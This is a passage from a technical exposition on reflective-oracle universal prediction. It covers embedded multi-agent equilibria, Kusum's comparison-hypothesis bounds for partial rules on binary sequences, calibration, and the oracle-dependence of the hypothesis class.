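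Wyeth and colleagues also convert a description of several agents into a description of one agent's environment. Given machines for the game and for the other players, they construct a machine for the remaining player's percepts by summing over everything that player can't see.

These conversions preserve probabilities only up to constant factors, so env(M^O) and ξ^O may still disagree about the next percept, particularly after actions the agent never takes. The conversions therefore don't determine whether an agent should count its own actions as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues take the joint view for several agents. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each describing the agent, its learning and everything around it. They use reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and contains a grain of truth, and they prove that under their simplicity prior an agent's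 policy always carries some information about its environment.

Their agents converge to what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, up to ε. Each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Copies of an agent can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game rules out. So agents with equally rich classes may behave differently, depending on whether they treat their own actions as evidence about others' choices.

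### Rules that cover only part of a sequence

The hypothesis ρ combined a rule for percepts with M^O's own probabilities for actions. Kusum (2026) develops this idea into a general method for binary sequences. Her partial models give lower and upper limits l(x) and u(x) for the probability that 1 follows the string x. If a model does not restrict this probability after x, then l(x) = 0 and u(x) = 1.

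For each model she constructs a *comparison hypothesis*, which uses M^O's forecast if it lies within the model's limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. For example, if a model requires a forecast of at least 0.7 and M^O gives 0.5, the comparison hypothesis gives 0.7.

The comparison hypothesis is computable from M^O's forecasts, so it belongs to the reflective class. By dominance, M^O's total logarithmic loss on any sequence exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most K(l, u) + C bits, where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. Positions where M^O already respects the limits add nothing to the difference.

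Suppose every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. The comparison hypothesis predicts the even bits with certainty, so M^O loses at most K(l, u) + C bits on all of them together. If this bound is 30 bits, M^O gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2 at most 29 times, however irregular the odd bits are. The bound grows linearly with the length of the rule, whereas the known bound on the squared errors of normalized M grows exponentially. Kusum's result covers every computable rule that always either predicts the next bit or abstains.

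The method also works for rules that leave something to chance. Let d_t be the distance from M^O's forecast at position t to the interval between the limits. Kusum proves that

Σ_{t≥1} E[d_t²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · (K(l, u) + C)

for every probability measure that respects the limits, computable or not. The proof needs one fact about relative entropy. Moving a forecast to the nearest limit reduces its expected logarithmic loss by at least the relative entropy between the new forecast and the old one. If the true probability of 1 is 0.9, moving from 0.5 to 0.7 saves about 0.25 nats, while the relative entropy is about 0.08. Dominance bounds the total saving, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into squared distances.

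For the noisy copier, both limits are 3/4 after action 1 and 1/4 after action 0. If K(l, u) + C = 100, the expected number of percepts for which M^O is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,466, whatever policy produces the actions. Solomonoff's theorem gives the same figure, but this result does not require the whole sequence to have a computable source. Kusum extends the result to events that depend on the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

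Her theorem concerns M^O, and the question of whether normalized M learns such stochastic rules remains open.

Comparison hypotheses also show that M^O is *calibrated* on every sequence. If its forecasts keep falling between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s on those occasions approaches that range, provided that forecasts near the ends of the range are given less weight. Otherwise, a hypothesis that shifted these forecasts slightly up or down would outpredict M^O by an unbounded margin, which dominance rules out.

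Kusum constructs another universal measure whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities, compressed into the range from 1/3 to 2/3, in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the stored values affect at most one forecast along any sequence. It is unknown whether the forecasts of M^O are also enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

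### What depends on the oracle

The class depends on which reflective oracle we choose. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any measure, some reflective oracle gives a class that contains it. A machine that runs forever places no constraint on its threshold, so the oracle can complete it into any measure. With such an oracle, a very short program that only loops could represent an extremely complicated environment, and a simplicity prior would give that environment a high weight. Every computable measure is in the class for every reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether this is true of any other measure.

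The results for several agents also assume that all of them use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, but more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The prediction bounds hold for any environment in the class, whether or not it contains an oracle.

Reflective oracles are at best limit computable, and the search for their answers is far too large to be practical. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they hope that its computable approximations can lead to practical methods.

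A limit computable oracle also leaves stronger opponents outside the class. A program with a halting oracle can compute ξ^O's forecasts to within 0.01 without querying O, then return the bit it estimates to be less probable. ξ^O never gives that bit a probability above 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits in every cycle.
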